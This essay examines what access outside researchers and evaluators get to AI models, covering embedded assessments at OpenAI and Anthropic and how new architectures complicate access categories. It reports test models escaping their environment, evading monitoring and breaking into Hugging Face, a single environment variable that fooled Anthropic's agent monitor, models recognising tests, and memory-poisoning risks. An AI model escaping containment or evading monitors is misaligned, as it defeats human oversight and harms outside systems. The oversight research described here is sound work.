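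The group of interviewees was small and uneven, with six working on alignment, four on evaluations and two on interpretability. None gave robustness as their field, so the conclusions about it rest on seven papers. Bucknall and Trager also left out work that mainly concerned reinforcement-learning systems and finished collecting papers in April 2023. The papers and interviews therefore provide little evidence about what researchers need to study the agents and reasoning models of 2026.

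### What people do with open weights

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, published a larger and more recent study in October 2025. Miller and colleagues chose eight families of open models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3, and looked for well-cited papers that mentioned them in the title or abstract. They reviewed 557 papers and found 258 that used a model in a way that required its weights, or 242 after removing duplicates. Many papers used models in more than one way, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

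| Category | Share of papers | Closest access style | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 67% (174 papers) | Fine-tuning | Training models on chemistry tasks until one beat GPT-4 on many of them |
| Examination | 27% | Inspecting | Tracking how weights change in training to see which data matter |
| Compression | 27% | Modifying | Shrinking a model from 12 billion parameters to 8 billion |
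| Modification | 16% | Modifying | Editing particular layers so that the model resists jailbreaks |
| Continued pretraining | 8% | Fine-tuning | Training Llama 2 on a large collection of medical texts |
| Combination | 8% | Modifying, often with fine-tuning | Merging a general model with a biology model |
| Hardware benchmarking | 1% (3 papers) | None | Testing a model's speed on a phone |

The match with access styles is loose. Bucknall and Trager mostly used "modifying" to mean changes made while the model runs, such as ablation, and not compression, which permanently shrinks a model to fit on cheaper chips. Yet compression was as common as examination. Hardware benchmarking fits none of the styles, because the researcher needs to choose the machine that the model runs on.

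Miller and colleagues also looked at how researchers used closed models. All 129 papers they found that used GPT-4 or Claude 3 involved prompting. A separate search found eight papers in which researchers fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's API. This access was enough for some experiments. One team trained models on invented facts of the form "A is B" and found that they couldn't work out that B is A. The team needed only 3,600 examples and didn't need to see the models' internals. Another team trained GPT-3.5 to plan a self-driving car's movements but couldn't find out how long the model itself took to respond, so they didn't know whether it was fast enough for a real car.

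Miller and colleagues left out papers that only prompted an open model, so the 67% is fine-tuning's share of the research that required weights. Its share of all research on open models is smaller. The sample also over-represents papers that name a model in the title or abstract, and it covers no open model released after April 2024. GPT-2, from 2019, accounts for 49 of the 258 papers.

"Required weights" often means that no company offered the same access through an API when the researchers did the work. OpenAI later added direct preference optimisation, but Miller and colleagues still count it as a use of open weights because the papers came first. Tinker and NDIF now let people do some of this fine-tuning and examination on someone else's computers, so many of the researchers may have needed particular permissions more than the weights themselves. The three hardware papers are an exception,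 since nobody can test how a model runs on a phone without putting its weights on the phone.

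## What access outside evaluators are given

Anyone can download open weights or pay for an API, but when outside evaluators test a closed model before its release, the developer decides what they can do and for how long. Evaluators have mostly been allowed to sample from a nearly finished model for a few days. In 2026, some developers began letting evaluators work inside the company, where they can also examine how it trains and monitors its models.

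### Testing before release

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues reported that evaluators typically got days rather than weeks of access. The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive or work against their developers, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues describe three access levels. The lowest, which they match to "best practice" in the EU's code of practice, includes at least 20 business days.

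Suppose an evaluator may draw 1,000 answers a day. If none of the 5,000 answers from five working days is dangerous, the evaluator can rule out only dangerous behaviour that occurs more than about 0.06% of the time. With twenty days, that figure falls to 0.015%. But the shorter period probably does more harm by limiting the time evaluators have to design tests for the particular model, fix mistakes in them and run them again than by reducing the number of answers.

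TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* reported in 2025 that METR complained of having little time to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and that it expected the models to score higher with more effort to draw out their abilities. OpenAI denied that it was compromising on safety.

The same testers got more than one version of the model. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI wrote that outside assessors of o3 had received early checkpoints as well as the final launch candidates. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* describes a broader set of tests for GPT-5, covering long autonomous tasks, scheming, laboratory planning and cyberattacks. Some of those testers had versions with fewer safeguards, and some could read chains of thought. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 comparison of GPT-5.6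 Sol with pre-release checkpoints and recent OpenAI models. All of this access is sampling, though from versions that customers never get.

For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR assessed each company rather than a single model. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and told it how they used and monitored AI internally. They also approved which non-public facts METR could disclose. METR designed the exercise to recur on its own schedule rather than with product releases.

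### What the rules require

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how developers can comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, and to giving them "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues note that "appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art or "other more innovative processes", and that the Code doesn't specify what any of these involves. A company and an evaluator could therefore disagree about whether a week of sampling is appropriate, and the text would support either reading.

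AEF-1, a voluntary standard for outside evaluations from the AI Evaluator Forum, requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". This is also vague, but it ties access to the question under study. An evaluator measuring how often a model refuses needs sampling, while one looking for a backdoor could argue for access to the model's internals.

The European Commission has powers that private evaluators lack. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the provider's documents aren't enough. It can request source code and access through an API or other technical means. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher,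 for refusing access. The article doesn't specify access styles, so the Commission would have to decide case by case whether it needed, for example, access to activations.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law. An auditor could do much of this work from documents, without running a model.

### From the finished model to the company

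In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment, evaded monitoring and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It also gives three general reasons why such tests are not enough: a model can do serious damage inside the company developing it long before release; many risks depend on that company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model; and models may recognise that someone is testing them.

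Embedded assessments are meant to fill this gap. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) defines them as assessments in which independent evaluators have access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents comparable to that of employees who do similar work. The evaluators usually work in the developer's offices. Nuclear regulators, bank supervisors and food inspectors already work this way.

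METR carried out the first one in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's internal agents. The evaluator found that changing a single environment variable, a setting that programs read when they start, caused the system to misclassify an agent's traffic, which made Anthropic's monitors much less likely to look at it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

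METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could ask how OpenAI had put together the data it gave them, and they asked for a fuller set of transcripts when the first set was limited. But they couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had far too much material to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

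### The pledges of September 2026

After these incidents, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised employee-like access, while Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support.

More than 100 people signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), published on 18 September. They set five conditions:

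- Evaluators are independent. They keep editorial control, do no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
- Companies bring in several organisations with different expertise and let them disclose their disagreements.
- Evaluators can publish their methods, findings and terms and speak freely to the company's board. Redactions are limited in time and protect only critical interests, such as security and customers' data.
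- Companies don't retaliate, for example by suing evaluators over unflattering conclusions.
- Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees who do comparable work, apart from customers' data, and can talk candidly to staff one to one.

OpenAI published its own principles four days later. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company wanted assessors to examine its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is adequately managing the risks of an activity. It also wanted them to test its safeguards with what it called grey-box access. Developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could ask for redactions. This offer is more limited than the fifth condition, since senior employees aren't restricted to grey-box access.

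Anyone drafting an agreement has to settle many details that the pledges left open. Charnock, Williams and colleagues, whose paper came from the research organisation GovAI, group them into seven questions:

| Question | Options | What they recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; restrictions on those agents; model alignment | All three at least |
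| How do they gather information? | Infrastructure, staff, documents | All three, on a par with staff who do similar work |
| How long does it last? | Fixed, flexible or continuous | Continuous |
| When does it happen? | When the developer chooses, periodically, after an event, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents |
| What terms apply? | Access rights, security, independence, legal protection | Agree on all of them in advance |
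| What becomes public? | Nothing, the fact of the review, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
| Who hears about serious problems? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, an oversight body, or a government | A senior employee, then the board or a similar body; later also governments |

They would also shift the burden of justification, which usually falls on the evaluator, to the developer. An evaluator would get any further information it requested unless the developer had a specific reason to refuse, and the developer would have to share that reason.

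### OpenAI's first agreements

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI promised them "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the announcement at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
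| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | At first, selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints, training data, test results, records of changes to training, monitoring systems, and researchers who can explain them |
| Goodfire, an interpretability company | Help monitor and debug training runs | Model internals, which it analyses with its own platform |
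| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sampling from checkpoints, transcripts from training and tests, monitoring records |
| Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory | Judge how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and similar behaviour | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected internal tests, many past transcripts, safety-case documents |

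METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run and has provisionally agreed to test OpenAI's monitors again. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although the company will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this work looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire's role is still notable because in January, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

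Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, or about 100 person-weeks, compared with three person-weeks in METR's pilot at Anthropic. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but may not request cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable.

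Another rule covers what Apollo learns from conversations. Suppose an engineer tells the team that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, perhaps from logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed account of the terms. Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI approves each staff member beforehand and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI declined. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which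 will also receive the unredacted findings.

Transluce's staff will test at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but Transluce can't publish results about such models. This matters because unreleased models were a large part of the reason for embedding evaluators. If the internal model deceived its users far more than the released ones do, Transluce would tell the committee but couldn't tell the public.

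### Does this meet the pledge?

Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to that of an employee. Its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity two months earlier. The agreement meets some of the letter's conditions, including editorial control and a direct line to the oversight committee. But OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property "and other non-public information", and nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is non-public. The letter would have limited redactions to critical interests.

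NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, as saying that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo can speak freely only with staff OpenAI approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

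OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list. That is useful for a planned interview, but less so for an employee who is worried about a project and may not want the company to know about the conversation.

Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements, since nobody had forced OpenAI to make them, but concluded that they don't meet the pledge Altman made on 12 September. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling a different commitment, under the White House Accord, and didn't mention Altman's pledge. By 4 December Apollo had also raised concerns, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). It said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against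 users or whether safeguards would detect this.

The critics are right about the pledge, but the agreements still give outsiders far more access than a week of sampling did, including records of training that pre-release testers rarely saw. Whether the agreements are a first step or a substitute depends largely on what follows. Transluce and OpenAI intend to do a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

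### A new access style, or several old ones?

Most of what embedded assessors do with models already has a name.

| Activity | Nearest existing term |
|---|---|
| METR draws answers from checkpoints of a training run | Sampling, from training snapshots |
| Goodfire analyses a model's internals | Inspecting |
| Transluce reads chains of thought from earlier runs | Outputs, shared as transcripts |
| Apollo reads records of changes to training | Documentation |
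| An evaluator tries to get an agent's actions past a monitor | Sampling, if the monitor is a model |
| Apollo asks a researcher why a test was dropped | None |
| An evaluator checks whether staff respond to an alarm | None |

The last two activities don't fit because Kembery and colleagues define an access style as applying to a model aspect. Employees and their habits aren't part of a model or information about one, though they affect how safely the company uses it.

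METR found a flaw at Anthropic in the software that decided which traffic belonged to which agent. Even having the weights of every Claude model, and permission to sample, fine-tune, inspect and modify them, would not have helped an evaluator find it, because the flaw was outside the models.

Embedding is therefore best understood as a combination of existing access styles, documents, and access to staff and procedures. It doesn't require working on site. Charnock, Williams and colleagues accept that evaluators could in theory work remotely with the same access as a remote employee, though they expect on-site work to give better context and security.

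Readers also learn little about what an evaluator can do from the word "embedded". It is used for both Goodfire, which looks inside models, and Transluce, which has announced only sampling and reading. Readers of an evaluator's report need to know which staff the evaluator could speak to, as well as what it was permitted to do.

### Access and evidence

An evaluator can have excellent access and still produce weak evidence. Days after the pledges, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raised the question of how to make sure the new access produces useful results.

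Imagine that a company lets an assessor see all two million transcripts of its internal agents, and that 20 of them contain an attempt to get around a safeguard. If the assessor reads 5,000 transcripts at random, the chance of finding even one of the 20 is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{5{,}000}{2{,}000{,}000}\right)^{20} \approx 0.049$$

or about 5%. A search tool that catches 80% of the attempts and wrongly flags one ordinary transcript in 1,000 would do much better. The assessor would have about 2,016 transcripts to read, and 16 of them would be real. The access is the same in both cases, and only the method differs. If the company had picked the 5,000 transcripts, even the 5% would be meaningless, because nobody outside would know how it had chosen them.

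The tool's error rates would also need checking. METR and Redwood faced a similar problem at OpenAI with AI agents they couldn't fully rely on.

Readers outside the company see only what survives redaction. NPR mentions a METR report from November on how much AI was speeding up model development at Anthropic, which alarmed people in the field. Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That reason may well be sound, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement rather than checking the reasoning themselves.

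A company can also influence evaluators without paying them, because it controls their future access. Transluce wants broader access next year, and OpenAI will decide whether to grant it. This doesn't mean Transluce will soften its report, and its promise to publish refused requests is a sensible protection. But evaluators would be in a stronger position if a regulator, or a contract signed in advance, guaranteed their next round of access.

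### What developers worry about

Developers' main objection to on-site evaluators is that they learn things nobody meant to tell them. They may overhear a conversation or pick up how engineers approach a problem, and Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who assess several companies could unintentionally carry this knowledge from one company to another.

Other industries have ways to limit this risk. European Central Bank inspectors work in lockable rooms at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to the relevant systems. Some senior American bank examiners must wait a year before they can take paid work from a bank they supervised. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest similar rules for AI evaluators, along with company-managed devices. They point out that an evaluator under such rules might be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to join a competitor directly.

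They also argue that working on site can improve security. A remote evaluator needs credentials that work over the internet, and attackers can steal them. In the company's offices, an evaluator can use a computer that never leaves the building. This argument seems right for deep access to internals, but it wouldn't justify bringing people into the office for work they could safely do through an API.

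Legal risk is harder to remove. An evaluator's notes can become evidence in a lawsuit. An American court, for example, ordered Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments remain voluntary, a company can avoid this risk by refusing to take part.

One suggested remedy, an exit clause that lets a developer withdraw before publication, would be a mistake. If ten companies accepted assessments and the three with the worst results withdrew, the public would see seven reassuring reports and might take them as typical. Giving developers time to fix flaws before publication and a right of reply would protect them without hiding the bad results.

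Assessments also take up developers' staff time. Engineers have to explain their systems, security teams vet and escort visitors, and lawyers negotiate terms. Charnock, Williams and colleagues reply that much of this work resembles taking on a new employee, and that template contracts would reduce it. They expect the burden to be greater for evaluators, because few organisations are qualified to do assessments. Some evaluators may have to take people off pre-release testing to staff an embedded team.

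## Why every list of access styles is provisional

New kinds of model complicate the list of access styles in a different way from embedded assessments, because a form of access that made sense for the chatbots of 2023 may not apply to a newer design.

Bucknall and Trager had warned of such limits outside transformer language models. Kembery and colleagues called all existing taxonomies provisional, partly because future models may allow styles of access that nobody has listed.

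### What researchers expected to survive

Bucknall and Trager also asked interviewees how much their work depended on the current "AI paradigm", meaning a trend such as deep learning or the transformer. People working on alignment and interpretability stressed that they needed to know a model's architecture, while people working on evaluations cared less about it. One evaluator said that if a language model weren't a transformer, "we wouldn't have to change much at all", because the tests used only inputs and outputs.

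Another interviewee pointed out that tests which ignore a model's architecture can miss problems specific to it. A further interviewee said that testing through an API relies on the system being a typical language model, whose likely failures testers roughly know. With an unfamiliar system, this researcher would want full access to the model and more exhaustive tests. A new architecture could therefore mean that evaluators need more access, even if their existing tests still run.

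How long a list of access styles stays current also depends on what counts as a paradigm. Bucknall and Trager noted that if language models count as one, models that use tools or handle more than text had already begun to replace it in 2023, and many existing tests wouldn't apply to them.

### A model that revises a whole passage

A diffusion language model starts with random or blank tokens and revises many positions at once over a series of "denoising" steps, instead of adding one token at a time from left to right. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), companies already use such models in production.

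*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall et al., 2026) examines a Google DeepMind model that fills a "canvas" of 256 tokens. At each step, the model computes logits for every position, and the software draws a candidate token for each. The software keeps the candidates for which the model's confidence is fairly high and replaces the rest with random tokens. The temperature falls from 0.8 to 0.4 during the process, which can run for 48 steps but usually stops after 12 to 16.

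Basic sampling still works with diffusion language models, since a user sends a prompt and receives text. Fine-tuning does too, although the model is usually trained to restore damaged text rather than predict the next token. Inspecting and modifying also work, because DiffusionGemma uses the same transformer as an ordinary Gemma 4 model. *DLM-Scope* (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on diffusion language models and found that changing the resulting features during denoising often worked better than steering ordinary models.

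Scoring a string, however, no longer has a simple meaning. Suppose a canvas has room for a city and a country, and the model is equally likely to write "Paris, France" and "Rome, Italy". At the first step, each city and each country has a probability of 0.5. Multiplying them gives 0.25 for "Paris, France" and also 0.25 for "Paris, Italy", which later steps would nearly always correct. At the last step of a run that produces "Paris, France", both words are already in place and each has a probability near 1, so their product is also near 1. Neither product matches the real chance of getting "Paris, France", which is 0.5. The simplest way to estimate that chance is to sample many times and count.

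A developer who promises to share log-probabilities would therefore have to specify which step they come from. A full canvas produces 4,096 sets of probabilities over 16 steps, while a left-to-right model produces 256 for the same number of tokens. The temperature also follows a schedule instead of staying at a single setting.

The new form of access is reading the unfinished canvases. Engels and colleagues asked DiffusionGemma how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, and told it to answer first and explain afterwards. By the fourth step it favoured 9. Over the next three steps it worked out the explanation further along the canvas, then changed its answer to 8. In another test, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3, used it to calculate later numbers and then replaced it, so the finished answer didn't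 show a digit that the calculation depended on.

Unfinished canvases are readable text, but an evaluator couldn't reconstruct them from any number of finished answers. Reading them therefore counts as inspecting, by the same test that put log-probabilities under sampling. Evaluators may not need to read them yet, because Engels and colleagues found that monitors which read only the finished text did about as well on DiffusionGemma as on the matching Gemma 4 model. This may be because long responses span many canvases, which the model still writes in order.

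### Reasoning in numbers

A latent reasoning model writes no chain of thought. It feeds its last layer's activations straight back in as the next input. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) writes this as

$$e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

where *h* is the list of activations at one step, *e* is the next input, and *g* either leaves the numbers alone or applies a small learned transformation. After a set number of these steps, the model goes back to writing words.

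Latent reasoning is attractive because it uses fewer tokens. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model in several ways. On arithmetic problems, a version with a written chain of thought got 59% right using about 30 tokens per problem, while a latent version got 56% right using about 13.

A latent model carries out its intermediate steps in activations instead of writing them as output, so an evaluator who wants to follow them needs permission to inspect the activations. Charnock and colleagues proposed three access levels, with the chain of thought at the lowest and full activations at the highest. These levels don't suit latent models, because a company could give an evaluator everything at the lowest level and reveal none of the model's reasoning.

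Scoring, on the other hand, becomes easier again, because there are no longer many possible chains of thought to average over. The latent steps involve no random draw, so each prompt leads to only one series of them, and the formula reduces to a single product:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_m p(y_m \mid x, e_1, \dots, e_K, y_1, \dots, y_{m-1})$$

An evaluator who can score strings could measure the chance of a given answer without ever seeing the *K* latent steps.

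The other access styles mostly still work on models with latent reasoning. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports that researchers can steer the latent steps as well as probe them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe translated latent steps by finding which vocabulary tokens each set of activations most resembled. For a problem asking how long someone spent on three 10-minute crosswords and eight 5-minute sudokus, the translation showed 30, then 40, then 70, which are the steps a person would take. On arithmetic problems the models got right, this method recovered an expected line of reasoning 65% to 93% of the time, depending on the model and how strictly the researchers counted.

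A developer could offer such a translation as a new form of access while keeping the activations private. But it would be least reliable when the model answers wrongly, which is when evaluators need it most. Using a second method that didn't require knowing the expected solution, Dilgren and Wiegreffe could verify a line of reasoning for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones.

Another new control is the number of latent steps. On two logic tests, cutting them from six to none hardly changed the models' answers, so an evaluator who studied those steps might have learned little about how the models reached their answers.

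### An agent that remembers

An agent's abilities depend on more than its model. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "systems gain" for improvements from tools, prompts and scaffolding. Its example is Google's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger. Big Sleep was the first such agent to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the people who could fix it. Goemans and colleagues warn that outsiders may find a better scaffold than the one the developer tested before release.

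All four styles still apply to the model inside an agent, but sampling changes first. The rule that 30,000 samples will probably reveal a one-in-10,000 behaviour depends on the samples being independent. If an agent saves a note after the tenth request that this user is testing its safeguards, the other 29,990 answers come from a changed system. An evaluator therefore needs a way to reset the memory between tests, or to test the agent with a memory like the one a real customer would have built up.

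Memory also makes it harder to say what counts as modifying. Changing a system prompt is sampling with a different input, and so is writing a note into memory, but the note can affect every later session. *Context Scaling* (2026) warns that stored material can change an agent's behaviour after its model has passed a safety evaluation, and that errors can build up while the weights stay the same. A user without permission to fine-tune or modify the model could change the agent's behaviour by getting it to save a false instruction.

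The new forms of access are reading, writing, deleting and restoring an agent's memories, and choosing its tools. *RADE* (2026) points out that memory is easier to repair than weights because someone can correct or delete one item without retraining the model. *Context Scaling* recommends keeping versions of both memory and weights, and making it possible to audit a restored memory separately from a restored model. Otherwise an investigator might blame the model for something the agent had read in a poisoned note.

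Choosing an agent's tools can matter as much as having access to the model. A government evaluator might connect an agent to a secret list of software flaws that the developer has never seen. Goemans and colleagues call the resulting improvement "asset gain". The developer couldn't have measured this gain beforehand, even with full access to its own model.

### A model that learns while it reads

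One of Bucknall and Trager's interviewees wanted to know whether a commercial model was "being continuously updated based on user interactions". In 2026 Goemans and colleagues still described language models as largely static, because training on new tasks tends to damage old skills. Researchers have nevertheless built models that update their weights during use.

In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) present a model that trains on its prompt. It predicts each next token of the text it is reading, measures its error and takes a gradient step after every batch of *b* tokens:

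$$W_i = W_{i-1} - \eta \, \frac{1}{b} \sum_{t \in \text{batch } i} \nabla \ell_t(W_{i-1})$$

This is the same kind of update as in ordinary training. With batches of about 1,000 tokens, a 128,000-token prompt updates the weights 128 times. The weights also update each time the model's own answer fills a batch. Only some layers in the last quarter of the network change, and each of them sits beside a fixed layer that preserves earlier knowledge.

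The method makes long prompts faster to process. At 128,000 tokens, a three-billion-parameter version ran 2.7 times as fast as a comparable transformer with full attention. Related methods work on models that weren't designed for test-time training. Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026) update existing layers of ordinary language models in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, and *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) reports a 5.6-point gain for Llama 3.1 8B on a test of questions about long documents.

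People can still run a model that keeps learning from its inputs, read its internals and alter them, but sampling is no longer separate from fine-tuning. A user who pastes in a long document is training the model on it, without the screening that OpenAI applies to fine-tuning files. Goemans and colleagues warn that such a model could drift into unsafe behaviour, either because someone feeds it poisoned data or because it accidentally unlearns its safety training.

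For a model that learns during use, new forms of access would include switching the learning off, resetting the weights, saving them, and comparing them before and after a session. The reset matters most because it can keep one user's document from affecting the next user's answers. Tandon and colleagues' method starts each new text from the same initial weights, but a provider could keep the changes instead. *Surprise Alone Learns Lies* (2026) studies assistants that learn facts from the people they serve, and recommends looking facts up in documents as the safer default when the facts change often or may need to be removed. In its tests, learning new claims also lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points on facts that the updates weren't about.

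An experiment from November 2026 doesn't fit the usual terms at all. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open-weight model, its graded answers to practice problems and a programming session in which it could read and change a copy of its own weights. It could run itself up to 20 times to test an edit. The software blocked gradients and optimisers, so the model had to decide on each change by reasoning. One operation available to it weakened what a weight matrix *W* writes in a chosen direction *u*:

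$$W' = W - \alpha\, u u^{\top} W$$

With *α* = 1 the matrix writes nothing in that direction, and with *α* = 0.5 it writes half as much. The best edit raised the model's accuracy on 490 unseen mathematics problems by 6.6 percentage points, to 63.8%. The edited model also ran out of tokens less often before finishing an answer. Smaller models in the same family either made no edit or made edits that broke them.

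The model sampled from itself, inspected its weights and modified them, achieving what people usually want from fine-tuning. Kembery and colleagues define model access as the way "individuals, organisations, and systems" interact with a model, which could include a model that edits itself, but their access groups contain only people and institutions. A company deciding who may change a model's weights would now have to consider the model itself as well.

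### Operations last longer than components

Bucknall and Trager's broad categories mostly describe operations: running a model, reading its internals, training it or altering it directly. But four of the 15 narrower forms outside "meta" refer to components, either attention or embeddings and the residual stream. All four come under inspecting or modifying.

An access style tied to one component is useful only while models have that component. Mamba, for example, replaces standard attention with a hidden state that it updates as it reads, so permission to view attention patterns is little use for studying it. Reading and altering its internals still apply. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that researchers have adapted steering and knowledge editing to Mamba and similar models, with varying success.

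Even a familiar component can behave differently in a new design. Many recent transformers use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of the layer's small subnetworks, called experts. If a researcher patches an activation in one layer, the router in a later layer may choose different experts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that the effect of the patch is then hard to separate from the effect of the new route. A researcher with permission to modify activations might also need to see the router's choices, or hold them fixed.

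DiffusionGemma complicates the argument. It kept its attention and residual stream, but scoring broke because it assumes that a model writes from left to right, even though it doesn't refer to any component of the network. So, more generally, a form of access becomes outdated when it depends on one particular mechanism, whether that is a part of the network or a way of producing text.

Broad categories of access last partly because they are vague. A researcher allowed to "inspect" a Mamba model can't tell from that word whether the hidden state is included. People planning an experiment will always need a detailed list of access styles for their specific model, and that list will need replacing more often than the broad categories.

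A model that learns while it reads is the hardest case to classify because the access styles overlap. One answer is to use the styles as descriptions of what an action does, so that a single action can fit several of them. It is also important to record how long any change lasts.

| Action | Runs the model | Reveals internals | Trains it | Alters it directly | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
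| Sending a prompt to an ordinary chatbot | Yes | No | No | No | No change |
| Setting an activation to zero | Yes | No | No | Yes | One run |
| Getting an agent to save a note | Yes | No | No | No, only its memory | Until someone deletes the note |
| Sending a long prompt to Tandon and colleagues' model | Yes | No | Yes | No | Until the next text |
| Letting Fan and colleagues' model edit itself | Yes | Yes, to the model | No | Yes | Until someone restores the weights |

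In deciding whether a change counts as fine-tuning, it is more useful to ask how long the change lasts than whether the changed numbers are called weights or activations. Tandon and colleagues point out that Gated DeltaNet, a substitute for full attention that takes less compute, can be derived as a small model that trains itself on the text as it processes it. The Qwen3.5 models that Fan and colleagues used have Gated DeltaNet in some of their layers. On that description, everyone who sends Qwen3.5 a prompt is training part of it. Hardly anybody would call this fine-tuning, because the effect ends with the conversation.

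For a model that learns in use, the broad categories still describe the access correctly, but they no longer guarantee that one kind of permission excludes another. A provider that grants only sampling of an ordinary model knows that users can't change its weights. If the model learns in use, the provider can promise this only if it reliably resets the weights, and an outside evaluator would need some way to check that it does.

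### Can contracts and laws rely on a provisional list?

A reasonable objection to building rules on access styles is that a contract has to say what each side may do, and a company can't comply with a law whose terms change whenever someone publishes a new architecture. In 2024, Kembery and colleagues found no major legislation that distinguished between access styles. They also noted that the EU AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model with systemic risk leaves out how the type of access affects the risk.

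One solution is to name techniques anyway. An agreement might promise an evaluator "log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens at each position", and both sides can quickly check that the interface returns them. But the same promise would be ambiguous for a later diffusion model and wouldn't cover the hidden steps of a latent reasoning model. A developer could then keep the promise exactly and leave the evaluator with much less information than before.

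The alternative is to name a purpose, such as "enough access to determine whether the model hides its reasoning from users". This would apply equally well to all the models above. But the parties may disagree about what is enough, as they can over the EU code's promise of "appropriate" access. An evaluator who has 20 days and spends ten of them arguing about access to activations loses half the time for the evaluation. The delay usually harms the developer less.

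Restrictions on users raise the same choice. Here are three invented clauses, applied to four ways of changing a system:

| Clause | Ordinary fine-tuning | Long prompt to a model that learns, then resets | Saved self-edit without gradients | False note in memory shared by all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Users may not train the model using gradients" | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
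| "Users may not cause changes that outlast the session" | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| "Users may not weaken the safeguards" | Depends on the result | Depends on the result | Depends on the result | Depends on the result |

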